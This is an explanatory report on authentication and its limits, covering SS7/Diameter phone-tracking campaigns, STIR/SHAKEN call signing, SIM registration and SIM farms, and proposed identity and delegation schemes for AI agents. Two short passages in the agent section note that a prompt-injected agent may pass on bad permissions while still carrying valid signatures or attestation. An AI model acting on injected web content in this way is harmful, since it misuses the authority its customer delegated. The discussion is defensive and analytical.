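3. They compared the messages' routes with documents in which operators list the carriers that connect them to other networks. For five of the ten SS7 addresses they tabulate, a carrier that wasn't on the operator's list had delivered the messages.
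4. They searched older logs for the same patterns, to find out how long each campaign had been running.

The first campaign had made more than 500 tracking attempts since November 2022, and the second more than 15,700 since October 2022. These figures don't measure how many people the attackers tracked, because a single target can account for dozens of attempts and many attempts fail. They may also undercount the attempts, because the researchers could count only messages that reached networks whose logs they had.

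One address in the second campaign belonged to a range allocated to Telenabler, a Swedish company. The Citizen Lab had publicly identified that address in 2023 as a frequent source of tracking. This exposure evidently didn't stop the attacks, as the researchers recorded over 1,700 more from the address between October 2023 and April 2025, or about three a day.

Miller and Lange think both campaigns probably used commercial surveillance systems that serve government clients. They found links between the second campaign and Fink Telecom Services, a Swiss company, but they don't attribute the attacks to it and can't rule out that someone else imitated its identifiers.

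### What the named operators said

Three networks appeared repeatedly as entry points for the Diameter messages: 019 Mobile in Israel, Tango Networks UK, and Airtel Jersey, which Sure acquired in late 2024. Miller and Lange, who wrote to all three companies, caution that an operator's address on a message doesn't mean the operator took part.

Nagar (2026) replied for 019 Mobile in *Questions regarding Citizen Lab Report* that the identifiers didn't correspond to any of the company's known equipment. The larger Israeli operator whose network 019 Mobile uses for roaming didn't recognise the identifiers either, and said its systems would have rejected such messages. Miller and Lange answered that this didn't change their conclusions, but that they would investigate further.

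The published evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. The researchers couldn't find 019 Mobile's network name in the directory that operators use to look up one another's equipment. They suggest that someone may have hidden it, but one would also expect it to be missing if an outsider had made up the identifiers. They established that other operators could reach 019 Mobile's network through another Israeli company, Partner Communications. The messages could have taken that route, but this finding doesn't show that they did.

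The evidence about Tango Networks is stronger because the equipment name on the messages was in the directory and matched the company's own filings. Miller and Lange infer that the attackers had long-term access, probably through a commercial arrangement. But an impostor can also copy a real name. Tango had not replied by the time the researchers added Sure's letter to their report.

Sure wrote that it doesn't lease access "directly or knowingly" for tracking people or intercepting their communications. It said it was investigating and had informed its regulators, and it asked to see the evidence. The denial is compatible with the Citizen Lab's findings, since a company that leases out access may not know what its customers, or their customers, do with it.

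If operators signed their messages, the researchers could have checked the disputed ones against 019 Mobile's key. A valid signature wouldn't rule out a stolen key or a careless lease, but the company could no longer plausibly deny that the messages were connected to its systems.

### Why 4G and 5G haven't solved the problem

The designers of Diameter knew about SS7's weaknesses and gave operators ways to encrypt messages and authenticate other networks. According to Miller and Lange, operators have largely failed to use them. Protecting only one link at a time also has limits, because a message from Portugal to Ohio may pass through several carriers, and a secure connection to the last one doesn't prove who sent the message to the first.

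The carriers are supposed to screen the messages they pass on. But in the first campaign, the carrier Syniverse delivered a message whose listed origin combined a Thai operator's equipment with a Chinese operator's network, when both should have belonged to the same operator.

Even if operators used Diameter perfectly, attackers could still use SS7. Phones often register on older and newer networks at once to keep working where 4G coverage runs out, which lets an attacker use SS7 to locate someone on 4G. British operators have promised to stop offering 2G and 3G by 2033, but Ofcom expects them to need SS7 after that for customers who travel to countries with older networks.

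The full 5G design adds a gateway at each operator's border, called a *security edge protection proxy*. Before two operators exchange messages, their gateways authenticate each other using cryptographic keys. They then protect the messages all the way from one operator to the other. If the operators let a carrier in between change parts of a message, the carrier has to sign its changes. The home network itself also checks the SIM's answer to the challenge, so it has better evidence that a roaming customer's phone is where the visited network reports it to be.

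However, most 5G networks still use Diameter to communicate with other operators, according to the Citizen Lab. Many have added 5G radio equipment to a 4G core, the central system that handles signalling. The new protection works only if both operators have the full 5G system and use it for roaming, so one operator can't secure its connections just by upgrading its own network.

A border gateway also can't detect whether an operator has leased out its access, or whether an intruder controls the equipment behind the gateway. But it can reliably identify the operator responsible, which would make a ban on leasing much easier to enforce.

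### How well do firewalls work?

A signalling firewall checks for messages that don't make sense. The woman's home network can use one to reject requests that no foreign operator should ever need to make, or a request about her from a Brazilian operator while she is in Portugal. It can also flag a message reporting her arrival in Manila 20 minutes after she used her phone in Lisbon, much as operators in the 1990s used impossible journeys to detect cloned phones.

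These checks can't catch everything, because some malicious requests are identical to ones that legitimate services send. Attackers also spread their requests across several addresses so that each source looks less suspicious.

The firewalls' performance in the Citizen Lab's cases is encouraging. In the February 2025 attack, the firewall blocked all the messages that Miller and Lange analysed, including the hidden text. In the November 2024 attack, the firewall blocked the opening requests, and the next 25 attempts, made through Diameter, also failed.

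But these cases are a biased sample. The data came partly from Cellusys, which sells firewalls, and a network that doesn't monitor its signalling would have no record of a successful attack. Miller and Lange cite industry surveys that found that operators were slow to install firewalls and were poorly protected against attacks that combine 3G and 4G.

An attacker also needs only one useful reply. Suppose a firewall stops 98 percent of false requests, and each request has an independent chance of getting through. The probability that at least one of 50 requests succeeds is

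1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

In practice the chances aren't independent, because a firewall that rejects a request will normally reject an identical one. That is probably why the attackers kept changing the operator's name and the protocol. An operator can respond by monitoring requests about each customer across both protocols and, after a burst of failures, examining further requests about that customer more strictly.

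Under the UK government's telecoms security code, large and medium-sized operators should treat all incoming signalling as untrusted. The code's technical measures take effect in stages between March 2024 and March 2028. The code doesn't cover the smallest operators, including some that leased out Global Titles.

### The American inquiry

In the United States, the FCC opened an inquiry on March 27, 2024 with *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Requests Comment on Implementation of Measures* (2024). The FCC asked phone companies how they were preventing location tracking through SS7 and Diameter and, as The Record reported, demanded specific examples of breaches. The comment period ended on May 28, 2024, and the FCC doesn't appear to have published any findings or proposed rules as a result.

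The FCC has since moved away from regulation in a separate proceeding. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), it announced that it had rescinded an earlier ruling on phone companies' cybersecurity and withdrawn the rules it had proposed based on that ruling. It argued that the ruling misread a federal wiretapping law and that the proposed requirements would have been ineffective. It also pointed to its work with phone companies to strengthen their security.

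Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner have asked the Trump administration to release an unpublished report on the security of American phone networks, according to Telecompetitor's *Senators Seek Release of Phone Network Report*. They say the report identifies serious vulnerabilities and that federal inaction on it has let foreign governments spy on Americans.

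## What do signed caller IDs and registered SIM cards prove?

Phone companies can't sign SS7 messages, but in the United States they sign a statement about the caller's number on many calls. These signatures are meant to stop illegal *spoofing*, in which a caller displays a false number to deceive whoever answers. Business phone systems can choose which number to display, and phone companies used to pass it along without checking it. This feature has legitimate uses, such as showing a hospital's main number on calls from every ward, but scammers use it to display a bank's number.

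The signing system, STIR/SHAKEN, combines protocols written by internet engineers (STIR) with the phone industry's specification for using them (SHAKEN). US rules required most phone companies to adopt it on their internet-based networks by June 30, 2021.

### How a phone company signs a call

Suppose the woman from Ohio is home again and phones her bank. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, outlines what happens:

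1. Her phone company identifies her account and confirms that it assigned her the number.
2. It writes a short statement that includes her number, the bank's number, the time and a letter (A, B or C) for how much it knows about the caller. It signs the statement with its private key.
3. It attaches the statement to the message that sets up the call, along with the web address of its certificate, which contains the matching public key.
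4. Any phone companies in between pass the statement along with the call.
5. The bank's phone company fetches the certificate, checks the signature and compares the statement with the call.
6. It can use the result in deciding whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

Because the statement includes the time and the number called, a scammer can't copy it onto a later call to someone else.

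To sign caller IDs, a company needs a certificate. It gets a token from the system's administrator and presents it to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire, and the company needs a valid token each time it gets a new one. By early 2026, more than 1,900 providers were taking part, according to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that sets the system's policies.

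The letter in the statement is the *attestation level*:

| Level | What the signer claims |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified that the customer may use this number |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but hasn't verified the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad, or it can't meet the conditions for A or B |

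Even a correct A attestation means only that the caller is entitled to use the number. A fraudster who opens an account and gets a number from the phone company qualifies for an A on every call. The signature also doesn't show whether the voice belongs to the account holder, or to a human.

A low level isn't evidence of dishonesty either. If the woman had phoned her bank from Lisbon, the call might have reached the United States through a gateway company that didn't know who she was, and arrived with a C. Convo, which relays calls for deaf people, told the FCC it worried that its users' calls would get a C and that phone companies would therefore block them.

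### Has signing reduced spoofing?

The FCC told Congress in 2022 that STIR/SHAKEN was effective as designed, but that its benefits depended on phone companies applying it properly. The FCC (2024) cited that finding when it tightened the rules on phone companies having third parties sign their calls.

The complaint figures are mildly encouraging. According to the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), complaints about deceptive caller ID fell 49 percent, from 57,075 in 2021 to 29,180 in 2024. Complaints about sales calls to people on the national Do Not Call list fell only 25 percent over those years, and rose sharply in 2024 while caller ID complaints kept falling. We would expect this pattern if signing had made spoofing harder without doing much about other unwanted calls. But people who get a scam call often can't tell whether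 the number was false, and the FCC may count one complaint in several categories.

Americans still get a lot of *robocalls*, automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 4.1 Billion Robocalls in September 2025* (2025) classifies about 60 percent of that month's calls as unwanted. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, extrapolates from calls to its own users. It put the year-to-date total about 5 percent above that for the same period in 2024.

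### How many calls arrive signed?

The FCC's report to Congress doesn't give the share of calls that arrive with a signature. The best public figures come from companies that sell products against unwanted calls, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.

TransNexus collects data from hundreds of phone companies that use its software. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) reports that 38.0 percent of calls arrived signed, the lowest share in 18 months. The share was 42.7 percent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026) and a record 54.8 percent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). The 12-point rise from March to August is surprisingly fast, and a change in which companies supply the data could account for some of it.

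TNS (2026), another supplier, reports that about 85 percent of the calls exchanged among the seven largest US carriers in the first half of 2026 were signed, compared with about 20 percent among other carriers. The large carriers' share had risen by one percentage point in a year.

Many unsigned calls started out with a signature. The signed statement travels in the setup message of an internet-based call, and older phone equipment, much of which uses SS7, has no place for it. If a call crosses even one older network, the signature disappears. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*, from a trade body for internet phone companies, calls this a leading cause of unsigned calls. A hypothetical example shows how the losses add up. If a call crosses three networks and each has a 15 percent chance of removing the signature, the chance that it survives is

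0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

so nearly four calls in ten arrive unsigned even though every originating company did its job. The FCC (2025) has proposed giving companies with older networks two years to upgrade them or adopt another method of authenticating calls.

### Which level do illegal calls carry?

In August 2026, TransNexus classified 1.6 percent of calls with an A as robocalls, compared with 3.8 percent of calls with a B and 7.8 percent of calls with a C. A call with a C was about five times as likely to be classified as a robocall as a call with an A, so the levels give some information about whether a call is a robocall.

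But A is by far the most common level, so about 39 percent of the signed robocalls had an A. Of every 1,000 calls that reached TransNexus's customers, 338 had an A, 57 a B and 80 a C. (These add up to less than the total share of signed calls, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.) Multiplying each number by its robocall rate gives about 5.4 robocalls with an A, 2.2 with a B and 6.2 with a C.

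Other estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. Numeracle, which sells caller identity services, and the American Bankers Association submitted their estimates to the FCC, which quotes them in its 2026 proposal.

| Source | Calls counted | Level |
|---|---|---|
| TransNexus | Signed robocalls, August 2026 | About 39% A (calculated above) |
| Numeracle | Illegal calls, 2025 | 48% A |
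| American Bankers Association | 12,900 calls falsely showing the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers | More than half A or B |
| TNS | Confirmed spoofed calls, first half of 2026 | 17% A |

Only the TNS figure directly measures false attestation. When a spoofed call carries an A, the signer has claimed to verify something that isn't true. Numeracle's 48 percent includes illegal calls from numbers the callers had the right to use, for which an A is correct. The bankers' figure combines A with B, a level at which the signer doesn't vouch for the number.

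TNS has also published figures on calls from invalid numbers, such as those no phone company has assigned. Nobody has the right to use such a number, so an A is always wrong. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to around 8 percent of these calls, while smaller carriers gave one to 57 percent. A year later, it put the overall figure at roughly 1.6 percent. That would be a large improvement, but TNS may have changed its method or sample.

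False attestation is much more common at some companies than at others. TransNexus tracks the ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls. In September 2025, 89.4 percent of the calls they signed had an A, and in August 2026, 71 percent did. An A from these companies is nearly worthless. A phone company receiving a call therefore needs to consider who signed it as well as the attestation level, and TransNexus recommends considering the signer's reputation when deciding which calls to block.

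### The fake Biden calls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, potential voters received 9,581 calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a local political operative who was not involved. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, had paid someone $150 to make the recording.

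Lingo Telecom, a Texas phone company, put 3,978 of the calls on the network and signed every one with an A. According to the settlement in the FCC's *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo received the calls from Life Corporation, a customer of 16 years. Life's service let it place calls from numbers assigned by other phone companies. Lingo signed calls from such numbers with an A if the customer certified that it would identify its own customers and that it had verified their right to the numbers.

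Life had provided that certification. Lingo had researched Life in the past and knew its calling patterns, but it did not itself check whether Life's client was allowed to use the number on these calls. Lingo knew its customer but hadn't verified the number, which is the definition of a B. When the FCC (2024) proposed a fine, it said the false A had made other phone companies less likely to detect the spoofing.

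The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty against Lingo for relying on someone else's promise, and settled for $1 million in August 2024. Lingo also agreed to give an A-level attestation only when it had assigned the caller's number itself, to collect documents proving its business customers' identities, and to refuse payment in cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency.

The signature did not warn anyone about the calls, but it recorded a specific claim by Lingo about each one. The FCC could later penalise Lingo for that claim without showing that the company knew about the plot.

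Signatures also help with *tracebacks*, in which an industry group traces a suspicious call to its source by asking each phone company that handled the call where it came from. A signature can speed this up by identifying a company near the source. In 2024, the group started 3,606 tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls and identified 714 phone companies, including 275 it had never encountered. The originating company warned the caller or cut them off in 69 percent of the completed tracebacks, down from 84 percent in 2023.

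### Showing identity to buy a SIM

An attestation can't be more reliable than the signer's knowledge of its customer. Many governments have tried to improve that knowledge by requiring people to show proof of identity when they buy a SIM card. The GSMA counted 157 countries with such laws in 2021. The United States and Britain don't require it for prepaid SIMs.

Supporters expect SIM registration to deter criminals and help the police find the owner of a number. In 2016 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, concluded that there was no empirical evidence that registration directly reduced crime. The GSMA isn't neutral, because operators dislike the expense of registration, but governments haven't produced a convincing study that contradicts its conclusion.

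Mexico has repeatedly tried to require SIM registration. It introduced a national register in 2009, and by 2010 extortion calls had risen by 40 percent and kidnappings by 8 percent, according to figures that the GSMA cites. People reportedly offered the register's data for sale. Mexico repealed the scheme in 2012. A 2021 law would have added fingerprints or other biometric data, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2022 before the register opened. In January 2026, Mexico restarted registration under a new telecoms law, which links each number to its owner's national identity code.

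Mexico's figures don't show that registration caused more crime, because drug gangs and the state were in violent conflict at the time, and extortion might have risen even faster without the register. A good study would compare similar regions that introduced registration at different times, but governments usually introduce it everywhere at once. The evidence does rule out a benefit large enough to be obvious despite everything else that was happening.

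The results are weak partly because a complete record can still be false. The Philippines began registering SIMs in December 2022. The following year, its National Bureau of Investigation told senators that its staff had registered a SIM using a picture of a monkey's face. Criminals can also use stolen documents, as they did in the subscription fraud of the 1990s, or pay other people to register. The register then leads the police to someone who may know nothing about the crime.

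The harm to honest people is easier to establish. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, most of them in poorer countries, where a phone may be the only way to reach a bank or a doctor. In April 2022, Nigeria ordered operators to block outgoing calls from lines not linked to a national identity number. The order affected about 73 million lines. Some were spares or long out of use, but many people could no longer make calls because they hadn't completed the paperwork or were unable to.

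Registration also ends anonymous use of a phone, which matters to journalists' sources and to people hiding from violent partners. Unlike a signature on one call, a register connects a name to everything done with the number. If the register leaks, people can't change their names and fingerprints. Having each operator hold its own records limits the damage from one breach, but more companies have to protect them.

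### Forty thousand SIM cards in Latvia

A *SIM farm* is a set of machines that hold large numbers of SIM cards and can use them all at once. In October 2025, police in Latvia seized 1,200 such machines containing about 40,000 active SIM cards, along with hundreds of thousands of other cards. According to Europol, the European Union's police agency, the operators rented out phone numbers registered to people in more than 80 countries.

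Their customers used the numbers to open accounts on social networks and other online services, which often send a code by text to check that a new user has a phone. Europol estimates that the operation helped create more than 49 million accounts. Investigators linked it to more than 3,000 fraud cases in Austria and Latvia, with losses of nearly €5 million.

Even if the farm had used half a million cards over its lifetime, each would have supported about 100 accounts. A phone number showed only that someone could read texts sent to it for a few minutes, but the online services treated it as evidence of a separate person. Registration didn't solve this problem, because the numbers weren't registered to the customers renting them.

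Criminals also run SIM farms in countries that don't require SIM registration. In September 2025, the US Secret Service announced that it had found more than 300 servers and 100,000 SIM cards at sites around New York. SIM farms also show a limit of call signing, because their calls come from real SIMs using their own numbers. The operator can truthfully confirm the number and may sign the call with an A, the highest level. TNS cites this kind of fraud as one reason to trust that level less.

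Registration can make buying SIMs in bulk slower and more expensive, especially if the law limits how many one person may hold and operators enforce the limit. The owner of a SIM farm then has to recruit or impersonate many people. That could put small farms out of business, but a farm that rents out each number many times can spread the extra cost over its customers.

### Giving signers a reason to check

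As with Global Title leasing, the company that earns money from a falsely attested call doesn't bear the harm. In its 2026 proposal, the FCC concludes that some companies skip even basic checks on the phone companies that send them calls because they want the revenue. Numeracle told the agency that originating companies are paid for "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". A shop that sells registered SIMs has a similar conflict of interest, since it loses a sale whenever it turns someone away.

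Some false attestations have more innocent causes. The industry standard leaves each phone company to decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number. A company may also be several resellers away from the caller, or may be handling a number that a competitor assigned. The FCC has proposed to allow an A only if the signer assigned the number or the customer presents a *delegate certificate* from the company that did. The customer could show this certificate to any other phone company that places its calls. Life Corporation could have obtained one for the political operative's number only if the operative's phone company had also made a mistake.

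Better rules won't help much if companies expect to get away with breaking them. Lingo's penalty came to about $251 per call. Wholesale rates for calls to American mobile phones are under a cent a minute, so carrying those 3,978 calls for a minute each would have brought in less than $40. A penalty that large strongly deters a company that expects to be caught. But suppose a company makes $50,000 a year by accepting customers it hasn't checked, and would face a $1 million fine if the FCC found out. It loses money on average only if its chance of being fined is above 5 percent a year. In 2024, neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any fines or penalties under the main federal law against robocalls and spoofing. Kramer's $6 million fine was among the unpaid fines that the FCC passed to the Justice Department.

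The regulator may not have to watch every voice provider equally closely. ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies robocalls, told the FCC that 45 carriers accounted for 90 percent of the problematic calls it analysed. The FCC's database lists 10,872 voice providers, so those 45 are fewer than one in 200. The obvious remedy is to remove the worst offenders from the network, but its success depends on how fast the authorities act and whether the same people can return under another name.

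Penalties also have to target the right failure. In 2015, Nigeria fined the operator MTN $5.2 billion, about $1,000 per line, for failing to disconnect about five million improperly registered SIMs, and later settled for about a third of that. A fine that large gives an operator a strong reason to ensure every line has a record, but it encourages accurate records only if someone regularly checks a sample of them against the people they name.

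Phone companies that receive calls can give signers an incentive to sign accurately without waiting for a regulator. If they give less weight to an A-level attestation from a signer with a bad record, more of that signer's calls will be blocked or labelled as spam. Its honest customers will notice that fewer people answer, and can move to a phone company whose signature other companies trust.

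## How can AI agents from different organisations verify one another?

American phone companies that sign calls belong to one system, and its administrator decides who may have a certificate. AI agents have no such administrator. When the travel company's agent from the Lisbon example contacts a small hotel, the hotel may never have heard of the travel company, and the agent has no account there to log in to. If the hotel also uses an agent to take bookings, each side has to check the other.

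The hotel might want to know which company operates the agent, which customer it acts for, what that customer has allowed it to do, and what software it is running. Most current proposals address only one or two of these questions.

### Signed web requests

Websites have mainly recognised automated visitors by their user-agent labels, which anyone can copy, or by their internet addresses, which cloud companies rent to one customer after another. In October 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) formed a working group, Web Bot Auth, to develop something better. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the group's main design. If the travel company adopted it, a visit to the hotel's website would go like this:

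1. The travel company creates a pair of linked keys and publishes the public one at a fixed web address.
2. Each time the agent requests a page, its software signs part of the request with the private key. The request includes the address of the public key and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The hotel's server fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
4. The server checks the signature. If it is valid, somebody who holds the travel company's private key signed the request.

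The web address is the identifier, so the company can change its keys without losing its reputation. The hotel doesn't need any earlier contact with the company and shares no secret with it.

Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. The hotel learns that today's visitor controls the same web address as last week's, and it can infer the operator only if it knows whose address that is. Meunier and Major leave delegation for later work, so the hotel learns nothing about the woman from Ohio.

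Signatures can also vary in how much of the request they cover. At a minimum, a signature covers the website's name, and anyone who captured one that covered only the name could reuse it on that site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and suggest that agents also sign the specific page and type of request. Cloudflare, which checks these signatures for the websites it protects, recommends an expiry of about one minute, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.

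The working group was due to submit the standard's specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, but in September it was still on the first version of its own draft. Companies have started using the design anyway. The same blog post lists OpenAI among the companies that sign requests, and Amazon's cloud business and Vercel among those that can verify them. It describes Google as experimenting with signing. Akamai's *Redefine Trust Web Bot Authentication* describes a similar service, which verifies the signature and lets each customer choose whether to allow, delay or block the visitor. Small websites can therefore use the system without writing code. But nobody seems to have published the share of agent traffic that arrives signed, so we can't compare the system's progress with that of signed phone calls.

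### Agent cards and registries

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 to help agents find and work with one another, and the non-profit Linux Foundation now hosts it. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a file listing its name, operator, the tasks it can do and the kinds of login it accepts. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, describes A2A as a lightweight way for agents to authenticate across organisational boundaries.

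The operator can sign the card. If the hotel has done so, the travel company's agent can check that nobody has altered the card to send bookings somewhere else. But A2A makes the signature optional, and because the card is only the operator's description of its own agent, a fraudster can sign one for a hotel that doesn't exist. The card also doesn't authenticate the agent's later messages, so the two sides still need a method such as OAuth tokens or mutual TLS.

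IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft from May, proposes a similar card for agents that use Web Bot Auth. It would list the agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A website could find these cards through a registry. It could easily compare an agent's actual request rate with the stated one, but would have much more trouble checking the stated purpose.

A registry adds to what a website's operator knows only if someone checks the entries. Some companies listed in the FCC's database of voice providers, for instance, have still carried illegal calls. The working group hasn't adopted the registry proposal, which is at an earlier stage than the signing design.

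### Proof that a customer agreed

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is better suited to handling permissions. When the agent tries to use the airline's booking tool, its software sends the user to the airline's own login page. The user logs in, sees which actions the agent has requested and approves them, and the airline issues a token that allows those actions on the user's account.

The airline also needs a way to refer to software it has never seen. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that MCP now identifies an agent by a web address that its operator controls and uses to publish a description of the agent. An extension lets agents hold their own credentials for jobs in which no customer logs in. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and the other large AI companies have adopted it, so it is probably the most widely used design discussed here. However, people who set up a tool with MCP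 can leave out authorization.

A customer's login works for an airline where she has an account. It doesn't help the small hotel, which mostly wants to know that she agreed to pay. Payment companies launched several schemes for this in 2025:

- Google's *Agent Payments Protocol* (AP2) has the customer sign a *mandate*, a statement of what the agent may buy.
- The *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, standardises how an agent goes through a shop's checkout.
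- Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* lets a shop check that an agent is one Visa recognises. It uses the same kind of signed web request as Web Bot Auth.
- Mastercard's *Agent Pay* gives the agent a special token to use in place of the customer's card number.

AP2 goes furthest towards connecting a purchase with a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls it the exception among current approaches because a payment service can trace the agent's authority back to a human. The mandate includes a fingerprint of the transaction, so if the woman approves a room at $140 a night and someone changes the price to $190, the fingerprints no longer match and the payment service can refuse the payment.

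Spending limits are harder to enforce when an agent does several things at once. Suppose the woman's mandate allows $1,500, and five instances of the agent each check the limit before any has recorded a purchase. Each finds $1,500 available, so together they could spend $7,500. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes an extension of AP2 that makes each mandate usable only once. It also proposes its own remedy, in which a central record reserves the money before the agent receives permission to spend it, much as a hotel puts a hold on a guest's credit card.

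The payment schemes' sponsors have announced many partners. That says little about how many purchases agents actually make this way.

### When one agent hires another

The woman's permission may have to pass through several companies. The travel company's agent might ask a hotel specialist's agent to find a room, and the specialist might use a third company's agent to compare prices. *AIP* (2026), a paper that proposes an Agent Identity Protocol, points out that when one agent delegates to another, nothing normally verifies the first agent's authority, limits the second agent's authority or records what happened.

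In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that each running instance of an AI system carry an identifier that connects it to someone accountable. An airline with two hundred bookings for the same seat could use this identifier to find the faulty instance. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed adding two tokens to the one that identifies a user under OpenID Connect, one to describe the agent and one to record what the user has allowed it to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement on AI safety research, cites South and colleagues' work as evidence that delegation is feasible with existing web technology. It also cites the OpenID Foundation's view that an agent should stop presenting itself as the user.

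Cryptography can ensure that the permission narrows at each step. One method uses a token called a *macaroon*:

1. The airline combines a secret key with the terms of the permission to produce a code. It gives the agent the terms and the code.
2. To delegate part of the permission, the agent adds a restriction, such as "search only". It combines the restriction with the old code to produce a new code, and passes on the terms, the restriction and the new code.
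3. The second agent can add another restriction in the same way. It can't remove the first one, because it would need the old code and can't work backwards to it.
4. The airline repeats the calculation from its secret key. If someone has deleted or changed a restriction, the codes don't match.

Only the airline can do the last step, because only it has the key. When a chain crosses many companies, each party can instead sign its addition with its own private key, so anyone with the public keys can check the whole chain.

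Suppose the woman allows flights and hotels up to $1,500, the travel company restricts the specialist to Lisbon hotels up to $600, and the specialist restricts the price-comparison agent to searching. The last agent gets only the permissions allowed by all three, so it can search for Lisbon hotels but can't buy anything. Combining the limits this way doesn't show whether $600 was a sensible one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an AI model may be choosing what to pass on. A model that has read a malicious web page might choose badly, even though all the signatures would be valid.

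The survey in *AIP* found no working protocol that combined narrowing permissions, records of completed work and support for both MCP and A2A. The paper lists seven properties that agent identity needs, and no existing solution had more than four. The paper's own software checked a simple token in under 0.2 milliseconds and added 340 to 380 bytes for each step in the chain, so speed and size are unlikely to be obstacles. It also rejected all 600 attacks in a test, which is a good result for a prototype, but the protocol's designers also chose the attacks. Companies that have never worked together would still have to adopt the same format.

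### What hardware can vouch for

None of these methods shows what software the agent is running. The best available evidence comes from the processor. Some server chips can run a program in a protected area of memory that other software on the machine can't read, and can produce a signed report on what they loaded there. Suppose the hotel will send guests' passport details only to a program that an auditor has examined and found to delete them after use. The check has four steps:

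1. The hotel sends the agent's machine a new random number.
2. The processor has already computed a fingerprint of the program and its starting settings while loading them. This is called *measurement*.
3. The processor puts the fingerprint and the random number into a report, and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The hotel uses the chip manufacturer's certificate to check the signature, and compares the fingerprint with the one the auditor published.

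The travel company can't invent the answer, because the signature depends on the manufacturer's certificate. But the fingerprint is only useful if someone the hotel trusts has examined that exact program. Changing a single character of the program changes the fingerprint, so a company that updates its agent every week needs a new audit, or at least a new entry on the hotel's list, each time.

The measurement can show which program the machine loaded, but not what the program will decide. An AI agent's decisions depend on the customer's instructions, the web pages it reads and the model's output, all of which arrive after the measurement. An agent that has just been compromised by a prompt injection therefore has the same fingerprint as before. Many agents also send their text to a model on another company's computers, and the travel company's chip can't verify that model.

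In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat these protections on Intel's and AMD's chips. The companies replied that the products weren't designed to resist physical attacks. This is a problem for the hotel because the company it is trying to check may have physical access to the server. A report from a machine in a large cloud company's data centre is more reassuring than one from a machine on the travel company's own premises, but the hotel then has to trust the cloud company too.

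Cloud companies already use hardware or similar checks to protect agents' credentials. According to the Singapore Consensus, Google Cloud gives each agent its own identity and ties it to a trusted environment, so that nobody can reuse a stolen credential elsewhere. This does not solve the broader problem of assuring another organisation that the agent will behave.

The table shows what the hotel could learn from each design if everyone used it correctly.

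| Design | Who operates the agent? | Who is the customer? | What may the agent do? | What software is running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | A web address | No | No | No |
| Signed A2A card | Whoever signed the card | No | No | Only the operator's description |
| MCP authorization | Sometimes a web address | The customer's account | Yes | No |
| AP2 mandate | Partly | Yes | Yes, for a purchase | No |
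| Signed delegation chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware attestation | No | No | No | Yes, as loaded |

### Borrowed names and missing signatures

Phone operators leased their Global Titles to companies that then sent messages under the operators' names. Web Bot Auth would allow much the same thing. A company that rents out cloud browsers could sign every customer's requests with its own key. A hotel receiving those requests would see the same web address regardless of which customer sent them.

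Meunier and Major give an example in which an agent belonging to "Alice" uses a rented browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request to a hotel. The hotel can then tell that the browser passed on a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether the agent authorized the browser to act for it. The browser company could also leave out the agent's signature, and then the hotel wouldn't know that another agent was involved.

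Delegation chains do better because they record each honest handover. But a signature cannot show that a company is secretly signing someone else's requests as its own. Ofcom had the same difficulty with Global Titles and had to order operators to disclose their leases. Websites can avoid having to detect such arrangements by holding the signer responsible for everything it signs, whoever made the request.

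A careless signer currently has little to lose. Lingo Telecom paid $1 million for signing false claims about a caller's right to a number, but a Web Bot Auth signature contains no claim about the customer, so a signer that accepts anybody hasn't made a false one. The only penalty is that websites may slow down or block the signer's address. That would matter a lot to OpenAI, but a company that set up its address yesterday can abandon it and set up another. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing in their design prevents this.

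A website can protect itself by accepting fewer requests from new addresses. If it allows an established agent 100,000 requests a day and an unknown one 100, an abuser needs a thousand new addresses to match one established agent. But an honest new company is also limited to 100. Card networks have more options than websites because they have contracts with the banks and shops that use them and already have rules about who pays for a disputed charge.

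The agent can also leave its requests unsigned. Signed phone calls lose their signatures when they cross older equipment, and attackers can still use SS7 to locate people with 4G phones. On the web, omitting the signature takes no effort. Websites can't refuse every unsigned request, because their human visitors don't sign either. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is not evidence of anything about the sender.

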